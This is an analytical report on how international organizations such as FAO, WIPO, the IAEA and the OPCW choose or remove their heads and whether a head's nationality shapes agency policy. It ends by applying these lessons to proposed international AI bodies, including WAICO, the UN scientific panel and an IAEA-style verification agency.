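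European governments also worried about the data. In 2021 an EU delegate objected that a laboratory attached to the initiative was monitoring "social unrest" around the world, which the EU considered beyond FAO's mandate. FAO's managers rejected closer oversight by governments and said that all the data they published followed UN rules. Their answer did not cover data that FAO collected but did not publish.

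Two days before the 2023 election, the German broadcasters also reported that FAO under Qu had helped supply African and South Asian countries with pesticides that Europe bans as too toxic. Asked about this, China's Foreign Ministry cited Qu's large majority as proof that members valued his work, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Its answer did not address the pesticides. FAO had formed partnerships with Syngenta, a Chinese-owned pesticide producer, and with CropLife International, an industry association that also represents Western manufacturers, so the policy would have suited American and European companies as well.

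Washington liked much of this agenda. Baumann notes that the United States shares Qu's interest in technology, data and private companies, and that an American deputy director-general ran the unit responsible for Hand-in-Hand. American voluntary contributions rose from $158 million in 2020 to $449 million in 2022. Hand-in-Hand was probably not mainly a Chinese project, since the American in charge of it would have been well placed to notice and Washington would have been unlikely to almost triple its contributions.

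Baumann found that under Qu, FAO neglected the right to food, which Germany had promoted, and that Qu almost never spoke of "rights". That fits Beijing's dislike of human rights language at the UN. Qu toured modern farms in Xinjiang in May 2026, according to FAO's *Director-General QU Dongyu*. An FAO head has good reason to visit a large farming region, and the same list shows that he met Japan's agriculture minister in Tokyo within days. But the tour gave China favourable publicity in a region where the ILO reported evidence of coercive labour transfers that year.

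### FAO and the war in Ukraine

Qu's response to Russia's invasion is the best evidence for the American view. According to a 2022 Foreign Policy article, he spoke about the war's effect on food supplies but not about the Russian blockade that was keeping Ukrainian grain off the market. In March 2022 he called sanctions "a double-edged sword" and argued against export restrictions, which Russia was also complaining about. The Diplomat cited leaked documents showing that FAO's management blocked an analysis that could have raised the price of maize before China had bought what it needed.

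Western governments then called a special meeting of the Council, although China voted against holding it. Eighty members sponsored a decision that condemned Russia's aggression and told FAO to monitor the war's effect on food security. China objected to the "politicization" of FAO's work and urged it to remain a neutral technical platform. Qu also insisted on neutrality. As a result, when Secretary-General António Guterres set up a group on the global crisis, he gave the work on food to the head of the UN's environment programme instead of FAO.

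David Beasley, an American and former governor of South Carolina, headed the World Food Programme, which is also based in Rome. In May 2022 he told the UN Security Council that keeping the ports around Odesa closed would be a declaration of war on global food security. Qu addressed the same meeting. Each man's approach to the blockade was close to his own government's, as one would expect if nationality mattered. But Beasley also had an institutional reason to speak, because his agency bought much of its grain in Ukraine.

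Guterres, who is Portuguese, is a more neutral comparison. He called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a breach of the UN Charter, which Qu would not do. But he also worked to get Russian food and fertilizer back onto the world market, so Qu's plea for open trade was not simply a Russian position. Many of the developing countries that had elected Qu did not want to take sides either, and a Brazilian or Indian head might have been just as cautious.

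If the leaked documents mean what The Diplomat's account implies, caution alone cannot explain why the analysis was blocked. This is the only episode at FAO in which management is alleged to have withheld information to China's commercial advantage. But the motive is an inference, and managers might have held back a forecast because it could have set off panic buying.

In *Who's to Blame for the Global Hunger Crisis?*, Courtney Fung, a political scientist then at Macquarie University in Australia, described American pressure on Qu as a test of whether Chinese heads of UN agencies would keep to Beijing's description of a Ukraine "situation" or join the governments deploring the war. Qu did neither consistently. Runde says that he used terms like "special military operation", Moscow's name for the invasion, but according to Decode39, FAO's statement on Qu's October 2024 meeting with Ukraine's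 agriculture minister called it a "war".

### American heads and American expectations

One of the better-documented cases of a head enforcing his own government's wishes is that of Luther Evans, the American director-general of UNESCO. In the early 1950s Washington required its nationals at UN agencies to undergo loyalty checks, and Evans refused to renew the contracts of American staff who would not cooperate with the loyalty board. They complained to the ILO's administrative tribunal, which ruled in their favour in 1955, and the International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's authority the next year. Evans acted under the extreme pressure of the McCarthy years, so the case is weak evidence about American heads today. But it shows that staff can defeat a head who puts a national demand above the agency's rules if they can appeal to an independent tribunal.

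Washington now states its expectations openly. In 2019 it asked Qu how he would make decisions independently of Beijing. In April 2025 its representative told the FAO Council that the agency must drop its diversity policies and use language recognizing only biological men and women (Karas, 2025, *UN food agency caught in Trump administration’s crosshairs*). The United States also wanted FAO to stop working on climate change. In 2026 Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, told a congressional hearing that "the U.S. will not fund organizations that act contrary to our interests" (Waltz, *Testimony Of Ambassador Mike Waltz, U.S. Representative To The United Nations*).

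The American demands at FAO were legitimate in form, because Washington made them in the governing body and did not instruct the staff. Washington made them while FAO had a Chinese head, which suggests it thinks money can influence an agency whoever runs it.

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who heads the ITU, is hard to test in the same way. Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026) reproduces the agency's own account of her first term, which credits her with an internal reform, more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations as members, and a coalition whose partners have promised over $120 billion for internet access. For her second term she has promised to help connect the 2 billion people still offline, improve cybersecurity and spread the benefits of AI.

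None of these aims is distinctively American, and China did not oppose her re-election. But an agency's press release is unlikely to mention a quarrel or a favour. A real test would be an issue on which Washington wanted something most members opposed, such as a decision affecting American satellite companies, but the ITU's account describes no such case.

The United States also benefits from customs that do not depend on elections. IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes how nationals of the Security Council's permanent members have held certain senior posts in the UN itself. Americans have led the political affairs department, the French have led peacekeeping, and Russians have led the counter-terrorism office.

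### Measuring the effect

Researchers have found that a head's nationality has a modest effect on hiring. Fung and Lam (2021), in *Staffing the United Nations*, found that Chinese staff numbers rose faster at agencies with Chinese heads. But those numbers started low, and American and European staff remained far more numerous at every level.

A broader statistical analysis of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 compared each country's staff numbers at an agency in years when one of its nationals held a top post there with years when none did. It allowed for worldwide trends, fixed differences between countries and agencies, and changes in each country's population, wealth, education and politics. A country's professional staff grew about 4 percentage points faster in the year after one of its nationals held a top post. For a country with 100 professionals at an agency, this would mean about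 four more after a year and 20 after five years.

The researchers found no effect on support staff, whom agencies usually hire locally. Countries' staff numbers had not been rising unusually fast before they gained a top post, which makes it more likely that the post caused the rise. Since 2010 the effect has weakened for rich countries and strengthened for developing ones, a group that includes China. Countries that vote like the leader's country at the UN also gained staff, even without a top post of their own.

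The researchers also counted deputies as leaders, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the head. By that measure, both China and the United States held a leading post at FAO under Qu and at WIPO under Tang. A government that loses the election but gets a deputy might receive some of the same benefit.

Money explains part of the result. Countries made larger voluntary contributions to agencies where their nationals held top posts, and more hiring from those countries followed. Donors can often choose staff for the projects they fund. A government can increase its contributions without winning an election, and its earlier contributions may have helped it win the post. In its report on China's influence at the UN, the US House Select Committee on the CCP lists China's financial contributions first among its findings.

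A seat on the governing council could have a similar effect. The researchers did not control for such seats, which large countries often hold alongside a top post. Economists found that developing countries received roughly twice as much from the World Bank's main lending arm while they sat on the Bank's board. The United States and China sit on many agencies' councils almost permanently, so some of what their critics attribute to a head may come from delegates, who approve budgets and question managers in public.

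*Who Runs the International System?* (Novosad and Werker, 2014) covers senior posts in the UN Secretariat rather than the specialized agencies. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held the most posts relative to their size. Democracy, spending on diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted how many senior posts a country held. American influence had declined, but the Secretariat was still more pro-American than the world as a whole. These correlations do not show that officials' nationality changed what the Secretariat did.

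The research therefore supports the claim that a top post brings jobs to the head's compatriots and is associated with more funding from the head's home country. It does not measure whether a head changes an agency's policies, which was Washington's main fear. The evidence for that comes from individual episodes like those at FAO. In a later study for the Lowy Institute (2022), Fung and Lam concluded that China's attempts to shape the UN had mixed success.

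### The successions of 2021

The number of agencies headed by Chinese nationals fell from four to two in 2021, when Liu at ICAO and Li Yong at UNIDO finished their second terms. Neither succession became a public contest like the one at WIPO a year earlier.

ICAO's 36-member Council, which includes the United States and China, chose Juan Carlos Salazar, the head of Colombia's civil aviation authority, in February 2021. He took over from Liu that August. The Council votes on the post in secret, so neither government's choice is public.

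The United States, a former member of UNIDO, had no vote on who would lead the agency in 2021. Ethiopia nominated Arkebe Oqubay, an adviser to its prime minister, and Germany nominated Gerd Müller, its development minister. Germany had something to offer as one of the agency's main funders. UNIDO's board, a smaller group of members, recommended Müller in July, and the full membership appointed him later that year.

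China kept a presence at UNIDO, where a Chinese national was a deputy in 2026. At ICAO, the policy that critics had most often blamed on Liu was the exclusion of Taiwan, and it continued after she left. The agency did not invite Taiwan to its 2022 or 2025 Assembly, both held under Salazar.

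## How two existing inspectorates chose or lost their heads: the IAEA and the OPCW

The director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna reports on whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is in charge of the inspectors who check that states have given up chemical arms. Both jobs include announcing that a member government has broken a promise, which the heads of FAO, WIPO and the ITU, who run programmes and services, rarely have to do. The IAEA and the OPCW are the nearest precedents for an AI verification body.

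A finding against a state can lead to sanctions or help another government argue for an attack, so a powerful country risks more from an unfriendly chief inspector than from an unfriendly head of the UN's agriculture or patent agency. Tariq Rauf coordinated verification policy at the IAEA under two directors general. In *The IAEA* (Rauf 2019), he writes that the director general takes instructions from member governments on policy, money and management, but "stands in judgement" of the same governments on safeguards, the checks on their nuclear material, and takes no direction on what to conclude.

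The IAEA applies its safeguards mainly to states without nuclear weapons, so its head seldom has to judge the United States or China. The OPCW inspects both countries. An AI verification body would also inspect both, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW is a UN specialized agency, but their member states choose their heads, as the specialized agencies' members do. Sam Daws, who worked in Kofi Annan's office when Annan was UN Secretary-General, compared the UN to the solar system in PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026), placing the specialized agencies in "a kind of Uranus orbit" and the IAEA and OPCW farther out.

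### The two-thirds rule in Vienna

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, appoints the director general with the approval of the General Conference, which includes every member state. A candidate needs two-thirds of the Board in a secret ballot, as the IAEA explained when it filled the post in 2009. If all 35 members vote, 24 can elect a head and 12 can block one.

The two-thirds requirement is harder to meet than the simple majorities at FAO and WIPO. Daren Tang's 55 of 83 votes at WIPO in 2020 would have fallen one short of two-thirds, and Qu Dongyu would have needed 20 more than the 108 he received at FAO. The United States and China always sit on the Board, because it reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Either can block a candidate with the support of 11 other Board members.

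Any member can nominate a candidate, who need not be its own national. The Board's chair then consults the members and looks for a consensus, sometimes with informal straw polls. If there is none, the Board votes in closed session. Rauf sets out the procedure that it adopted for the 2019 selection:

- The Board drops the last-placed candidate after each ballot until two remain, and then holds up to three ballots between those two.
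- If neither reaches two-thirds, a further ballot decides by simple majority which of them is the "leading candidate".
- The Board votes yes or no on the leading candidate and, if that fails, on the other one.
- If both fail, the Board asks for new nominations within two weeks. The defeated candidates may stand again.

Rauf objected to the separate vote on the leading candidate because he thought it gave governments a chance to buy the last few votes. He wanted the Board either to vote once more without a break or to start again with new candidates. He also wrote that recent selections might have become vulnerable to vote swapping with other organizations, promises of senior posts, and "government to government loans". He named no country and gave no example, so his account supports the general suspicion about inducements but not any particular charge.

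The UN's Joint Inspection Unit had reached a similar view in 2009, in a report on how UN bodies choose their heads. Its inspectors had heard of candidates and governments offering gifts, trips, jobs and donations in exchange for votes, and they recommended that governing bodies ban the practice. Ten years later Rauf was still asking the IAEA's Board to adopt an ethics policy.

### The selection of Yukiya Amano in 2009

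The IAEA's first head, Sterling Cole, was an American who served from 1957 to 1961. According to Rauf, governments then decided that the Cold War rivals should leave the post to a neutral country, and two Swedes held it for the next 36 years. Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt followed in 1997. To succeed him in 2009, Japan nominated its ambassador to the agency, Yukiya Amano, and South Africa nominated Abdul Samad Minty.

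In *IAEA/MARCH BOARD* (2009), a leaked cable written three weeks before the vote, diplomats at the US Mission to the UN in Vienna calculated that Amano was close to the 24 votes he needed. They listed Mexico, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China as officially undecided and reported "rumblings" that Russia and China were leaning towards Minty. This was hearsay, and the ballot was secret, so China's vote is unknown.

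The two sides had also argued about the date. Amano's supporters wanted an early vote and Minty's wanted to wait until June. The chair, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, settled on 26 and 27 March, which left time to call for new candidates if nobody won. She planned three ballots on the first day and an overnight break so that delegations could consult and obtain new instructions. Rauf later wanted to abolish such breaks because they also give governments time to bargain.

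Amano led throughout but did not win. PBS (2009) reported six rounds over the two days, which fits the procedure for a complete deadlock: three ballots between the two candidates, one to determine the leader, and a yes-or-no vote on each man. Amano's best result was one vote short of election, according to Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. Western governments generally supported him, while Minty's support came mainly from developing countries. Minty's supporters had no prospect of electing him, but they had enough votes to block Amano.

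The Board reopened nominations, and Amano and Minty stood again, along with new European candidates. On 2 July the Board reduced the field to Amano and Minty, and Amano won with 23 votes in favour, 11 against and one abstention. Because abstentions do not count, he needed two-thirds of 34 votes rather than 35, which lowered the requirement from 24 to 23. If the abstaining government had voted against him, he would have been one vote short again.

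The General Conference approved Amano's appointment that September despite the narrow result, and in March 2013 the Board gave him a second term by acclamation, according to the IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2013). China and Russia were on the Board at the time and did not force a vote.

### What the cables show about Amano

The March cable shows that American diplomats wanted Amano to win and were counting votes for him, but it records no promise from him. It also shows that they lobbied other governments over the rules, since Saudi Arabia spoke in favour of limiting directors general to two terms "at our encouragement".

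A second cable from the same mission did more damage to Amano's reputation. American diplomats wrote it in October 2009, after his election but before he took office, and WikiLeaks published it the following year. They reported that he had assured the American ambassador more than once that he was firmly on Washington's side on the main strategic questions, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's nuclear programme.

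If the cable is accurate, Amano should not have said this, because he would soon have to judge Iran's conduct impartially. But the cable is an American account of private conversations, written by diplomats with an interest in showing that their candidate had been a good choice. Amano may also have been telling the United States, the agency's largest contributor, what it wanted to hear.

His later findings are better evidence, but they are mixed. In November 2011 he published a long account of the evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive device. Much of the material had reached the agency before he took office, and ElBaradei had been reluctant to publish it because he doubted that inspectors had verified enough of it. Another head might therefore have decided not to publish, and publication suited Washington.

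In 2015, however, the agency under Amano concluded that Iran's organized weapons effort had ended in 2003, and that there was no credible sign of such work after 2009. From 2016 he reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the limits in its nuclear deal with the major powers. He kept doing so after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, when a finding that Iran was cheating would have been useful to the White House. The cable shows that Amano was close to Washington in 2009, but not that he changed a finding to please it.

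### Term limits and the selection of Rafael Grossi in 2019

During the 2009 campaign Amano promised not to seek a third term. The United States and the EU wanted to make two terms the rule. Russia objected that the IAEA was unlike other agencies and had benefited from long-serving heads. Developing countries tied the question to the distribution of senior posts, and the Board dropped it. In 2017 Amano began a third term despite his promise, and the Board did not object.

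He died in office in July 2019, so the Board had to find a successor quickly. It adopted a procedure on 2 August and closed nominations on 5 September. Buenos Aires Times' *Grossi one of four candidates for top job at UN nuclear watchdog* (2019) reported four names:

- Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador to the agency
- Cornel Feruta of Romania, the acting director general
- Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso, head of the organization that monitors nuclear tests
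- Marta Žiaková of Slovakia, who ran her country's nuclear regulator

The race came down to Grossi and Feruta, and in late October Grossi won with 24 votes, the minimum needed when all 35 governors take part. The Board then appointed him by acclamation in open session, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints its sixth director general*. He took office on 3 December, the day after a special session of the General Conference.

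None of the four candidates was American, Chinese or Russian, and neither Washington nor Beijing turned the race into a public contest, though they had fought over FAO only months earlier. The two-thirds rule is one likely reason. A Chinese or American candidate would easily have drawn the 12 opponents needed to block them, so neither government had much to gain from nominating one. The custom since 1961 of leaving the post to other countries would also have discouraged a nomination.

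A candidate from a third country need not be neutral. Japan is an American ally, and most of Amano's support came from Western governments. The rule keeps out candidates whom a third of the Board strongly opposes, but a candidate who is closer to one power than to the other can still win.

### A chief inspector who wants another job

Grossi's second term runs until 2 December 2027, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. But in November 2025 Argentina nominated him to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General. That post requires the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto, so he spent 2026 seeking the support of all five while still leading the IAEA.

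The General Assembly had asked candidates who held UN posts to consider suspending their work, and the presidents of the Assembly and the Council repeated the request when they opened nominations. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica stepped back from her post at the UN's trade body. Grossi replied that the text only obliged him to consider suspending his work, that he had considered it, and that the nature of his duties required him to stay.

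Grossi's critics described two ways his campaign could affect his work as an inspector. A former senior UN official told PassBlue that if something happened at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupies, Moscow could tell Grossi to back off and he would have its veto in mind. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a specialist in international law, expected Grossi to avoid angering the United States and noted that he had held several closed-door meetings with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which heads of agencies rarely get.

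Iran has accused Grossi of partisanship. Jean Krasno, who chairs a campaign to elect a woman as Secretary-General, thought he had quietly helped the American and Israeli case by stating that Iran was not in compliance shortly before the attacks of June 2025. But after the two countries attacked Iran again in February 2026, Grossi called for restraint and diplomacy. Other critics say he has gone too far in trying to reach agreements with Tehran, according to the Sunday Times' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026). None of this shows that he changed a finding to win votes, but it does show that an inspector can do little to dispel the suspicion while asking the same governments for another job.

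In November 2026, Grossi proposed to the Board that Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, become his deputy for nuclear energy, and that an American become his deputy for management. ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026) reports that Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov over Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Ukraine's foreign minister called the choice "categorically unacceptable" and linked it to Grossi's campaign.

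Grossi answered that he was appointing a person with technical experience, not a country. A more ordinary explanation than the campaign is that he was keeping the post with Russia, much as Tang has kept the deputy posts at WIPO with the United States and China. The previous holder, whom the agency suspended in September, was also Russian.

If he did hope to win over Moscow, there is no sign in the published counts that it worked. In the straw poll of 20 November, nine of the Security Council's 15 members encouraged his candidacy and four discouraged it, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). Ten days later, seven were in favour and eight against, including three permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

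Analysts had told Al Jazeera that China and Russia were unlikely to support a candidate as closely aligned with Washington as Grossi. Three permanent members opposed him, so even if China and Russia were two of them, the third must have been Britain, France or the United States. Al Majalla's *Deadlock in UN succession battle could leave a vacuum* says the United States supports Grossi. But Boston 25 News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* reported that American officials had said privately in October that no candidate was ideal, so American support may have come late or been lukewarm.

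By early December the Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a candidate, and diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates. If Grossi loses, he can finish his term in Vienna, and the IAEA's Statute does not prevent him from seeking a third term. No one appears to have announced a bid to succeed him. For the 2009 selection, the Board announced its procedure about 14 months before the new term began. The same timetable for a term starting in December 2027 would put the call for nominations in late 2026, while Grossi was still a candidate in New York.

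### The removal of José Bustani

The two-thirds rule protects a government against the appointment of a head it cannot accept, but the government can still lose confidence in a head already in office. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997, and the members re-elected him unanimously in 2000, with American support. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he resign. It accused him of mismanaging the organization's finances, demoralizing its staff and taking ill-judged initiatives, and threatened to withhold its contribution, 22 percent of the budget. Bustani said the real reason was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. That would have opened Iraq to his inspectors and weakened the American case for war.

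He refused to go. A motion of no confidence failed in the OPCW's Executive Council, so Washington called a special session of all the member states. On 22 April 2002 they dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If 18 of the abstaining governments had voted no, the motion would have failed. In July 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization found the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages. The OPCW had appointed his successor a year earlier, and Bustani did not return to office.

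A power that loses a selection, or regrets one, can therefore still try to remove the head later. In 2002 the United States had enough money to make its threat credible, and it only needed other governments not to oppose it. China could try the same at a body that depended on its contributions, although it would also need enough members to vote with it. Rauf called the dismissal an "ill-considered decision" and warned that removing an IAEA head over safeguards would greatly harm that agency's integrity. He also wanted the Board to write procedures for ending a director general's service.

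Washington had less success at the IAEA in 2005, when it tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he had contradicted its claims that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Twelve of the 35 governors could have blocked him, but Washington found so little support that it gave up, and the Board reappointed him without a vote.

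## The AI bodies founded or proposed by late 2026, and how their heads would be chosen

No international organization inspects AI developers or checks whether governments keep promises about AI. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models before release, but each belongs to one government and relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, wrote for PassBlue in 2026 that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work.

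Governments have founded two international AI bodies, both with more modest tasks than inspection: the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai, and a scientific panel at the UN. A company, a former UN official and several groups of researchers have proposed bodies with inspection powers. Most of these proposals cover what the body would check in much more detail than who would run it.

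### What WAICO's members signed

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. Three days earlier, the White House had published an AI Action Plan with a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

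Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But WAICO is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, so it is not a specialized agency.

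A Chinese-language Xinhua report lists three priorities for WAICO. It will help developing countries get access to AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and encourage open-source development. It will also support the UN's role in governing AI. According to the report, membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others.

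WAICO is unlikely to become an inspectorate, because China has recruited members by assuring them that there will be few limits for inspectors to check. The word "unnecessary" in its promise about constraints leaves some room to add limits later, but a government that joined for training and technology would have little reason to agree to them.

WAICO could matter more for technical standards. Its main functions include harmonizing standards and making AI systems compatible, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities. This overlaps with the work of the ITU, which has an American secretary-general until her second term ends. In WAICO, China can discuss standards without the United States present, although companies that sell worldwide would still need standards that other markets accept.

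### Who joined and who stayed out

The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding members were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The African and Asian members included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Ethiopia and Cameroon, which was at the centre of the debt allegation in the FAO race.

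Eight more countries had signed by the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records their signatures, which brought the total to 37, about a fifth of the UN's 193 members.

No Western country, including the United States, signed, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. India did not sign either. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference that followed the signing, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many governments attended without joining.

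The Decoder calls WAICO China's clearest attempt yet to build a parallel structure for governing AI. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, says that Serbia's membership should be a "wake-up call" for Europe and that China's bid for leadership is still more aspiration than influence.

Membership does not mean taking China's side, however. Serbia and Brazil also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group tied to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Serbia hosted the partnership's summit in Belgrade in December 2024. Signing in Shanghai has few drawbacks for a government that wants technology and training from both sides.

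At the conference, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League. He also promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system that warns of extreme weather. China Economic Review does not describe these offers as conditional on joining WAICO. The offers are public and open to whole regions, unlike the private inducements that critics alleged at FAO, but they probably made membership more attractive.

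### How WAICO will choose its leaders

Under Article 5 of its agreement, WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The agreement does not define the chairperson's authority, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, who presumes the Council will define it in its rules of procedure.

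The chairperson will preside over the member governments, but the official who runs the staff in Shanghai will be more like the head of a specialized agency. Neither the Foreign Ministry's announcement nor Xinhua's reports from the signing name that official or explain how the members will choose one.

If the appointment is an ordinary Council decision, Article 7 will govern it. Two-thirds of the members must attend. They must first try to reach a consensus and, if every effort fails, can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. If all 37 signatories become full members, at least 25 will have to attend. If only 25 attend and vote, 17 could choose a head. If all 37 vote, a candidate would need 25 votes, so 13 governments could block an appointment.

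WAICO requires the same majority as the IAEA's Board of Governors, where it made American and Chinese candidates hard to elect. The effect would be different at WAICO because the United States and its allies have no votes. Only governments that had chosen to join an organization that China proposed and hosts could vote against a Chinese candidate. China has no formal veto, but the effort to reach consensus would make it awkward to appoint someone China openly opposed.

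Other organizations that China has founded or hosts are the best guide to what its members might do:

- The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing has had two presidents since it opened in 2016, both Chinese. Votes there depend mostly on shareholdings, and China holds enough to block any candidate.
- The International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in 2025, chose Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong, as its first secretary-general.
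- The New Development Bank in Shanghai, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded together, rotates its presidency. An Indian held it first, followed by two Brazilians.

China was the dominant founder of the two organizations that chose Chinese nationals to lead them, but it had equal partners at the New Development Bank. WAICO looks more like the first two, so a Chinese national is the most likely first head. But Xi has described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China could strengthen that claim by backing an African or Southeast Asian candidate and keeping the deputy's post, much as it has kept a deputy's post at WIPO.

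### The UN's scientific panel

In a resolution of 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference of governments. The panel assesses published evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and effects on societies. It does not inspect anyone, and its reports are not supposed to prescribe policy.

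Governments also limited both bodies to non-military AI. This limit had already appeared in a negotiating draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). A verification body with the same limit would have trouble with the most advanced models, because companies sell the same systems to armies and civilian customers.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the people on it. No country may have more than two members. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

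A power that wanted its own national as a co-chair would have to influence the Secretary-General's list and then the votes of 40 scientists. It would gain rather little, since the co-chairs lead a group of experts and have no agency staff or budget to direct. The nationality rule also removes much of the reason to campaign, because each power can expect two seats anyway.

The Assembly appointed the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and most US allies voted in favour. The members included two Americans and two Chinese. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, the Associated Press reported.

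Washington, which had objected to a candidate in the FAO and WIPO races, objected here to the body itself and had almost no support. The vote was open, so its allies were willing to be seen disagreeing with it about whether the UN should have any role in AI.

In July the panel published a preliminary report, which it describes as an assessment without an optimistic or pessimistic slant. The first members' terms end in early 2029, and Guterres's successor, whom the Security Council was still trying to choose in December 2026, will recommend their replacements.

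### OpenAI's proposal for an American-led body

In May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. He said it could resemble the IAEA and grow out of links between the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and similar institutes in other countries. Bloomberg first reported his remarks, which also appear in Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*.

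OpenAI's leaders proposed a stronger body in 2023, when they wrote that the world would probably need an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict the release of models. Lehane's proposal, as Fox Business describes it, concerns standards for safer and more resilient systems. OpenAI would be one of the first companies such a body examined, so it has an interest in one led by its own government and built on tests it already accepts voluntarily.

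Lehane did not explain how the body would choose a head. "Led by the U.S." could mean that an American would hold the post, or that Washington would supply most of the money and technical staff and accept a head from another country. The IAEA comparison fits the second reading better, since the only American to lead that agency left in 1961. China would find it hard to join a body that always had an American head, because the United States is its closest competitor in AI.

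Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The United States was its first chair, and China was not a member. If the network became an international organization and admitted China later, the founders could settle the rules and perhaps appoint the first head before China had a vote.

Fox Business reported that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would support China's participation. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said at the time that the two countries might share some interests, such as keeping AI away from "rogue actors" who would use it for cyberattacks. But he expected the results to be "a little bit limited", because each country still had to protect itself from the other.

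### A small evaluation unit at the UN

Accascina made a more modest proposal for a small permanent UN unit that evaluates AI models, using assets the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre. AI companies would extend their voluntary agreements with the British and American governments to this unit. He argues that the companies would gain a safety credential that more countries trust.

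He complains that the United States decides alone on matters that affect everyone. He cites a recent case in which the White House used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's most capable model, then two weeks later allowed about a hundred American institutions to use it. He writes that European officials were frustrated by their dependence on such decisions.

Accascina acknowledges that neither the United States nor China is keen to open its laboratories. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union, then rivals, also seemed reluctant to open up their nuclear technology in 1953, yet the IAEA was operating four years later. The comparison is weaker than it looks because IAEA safeguards fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons, not on those two rivals.

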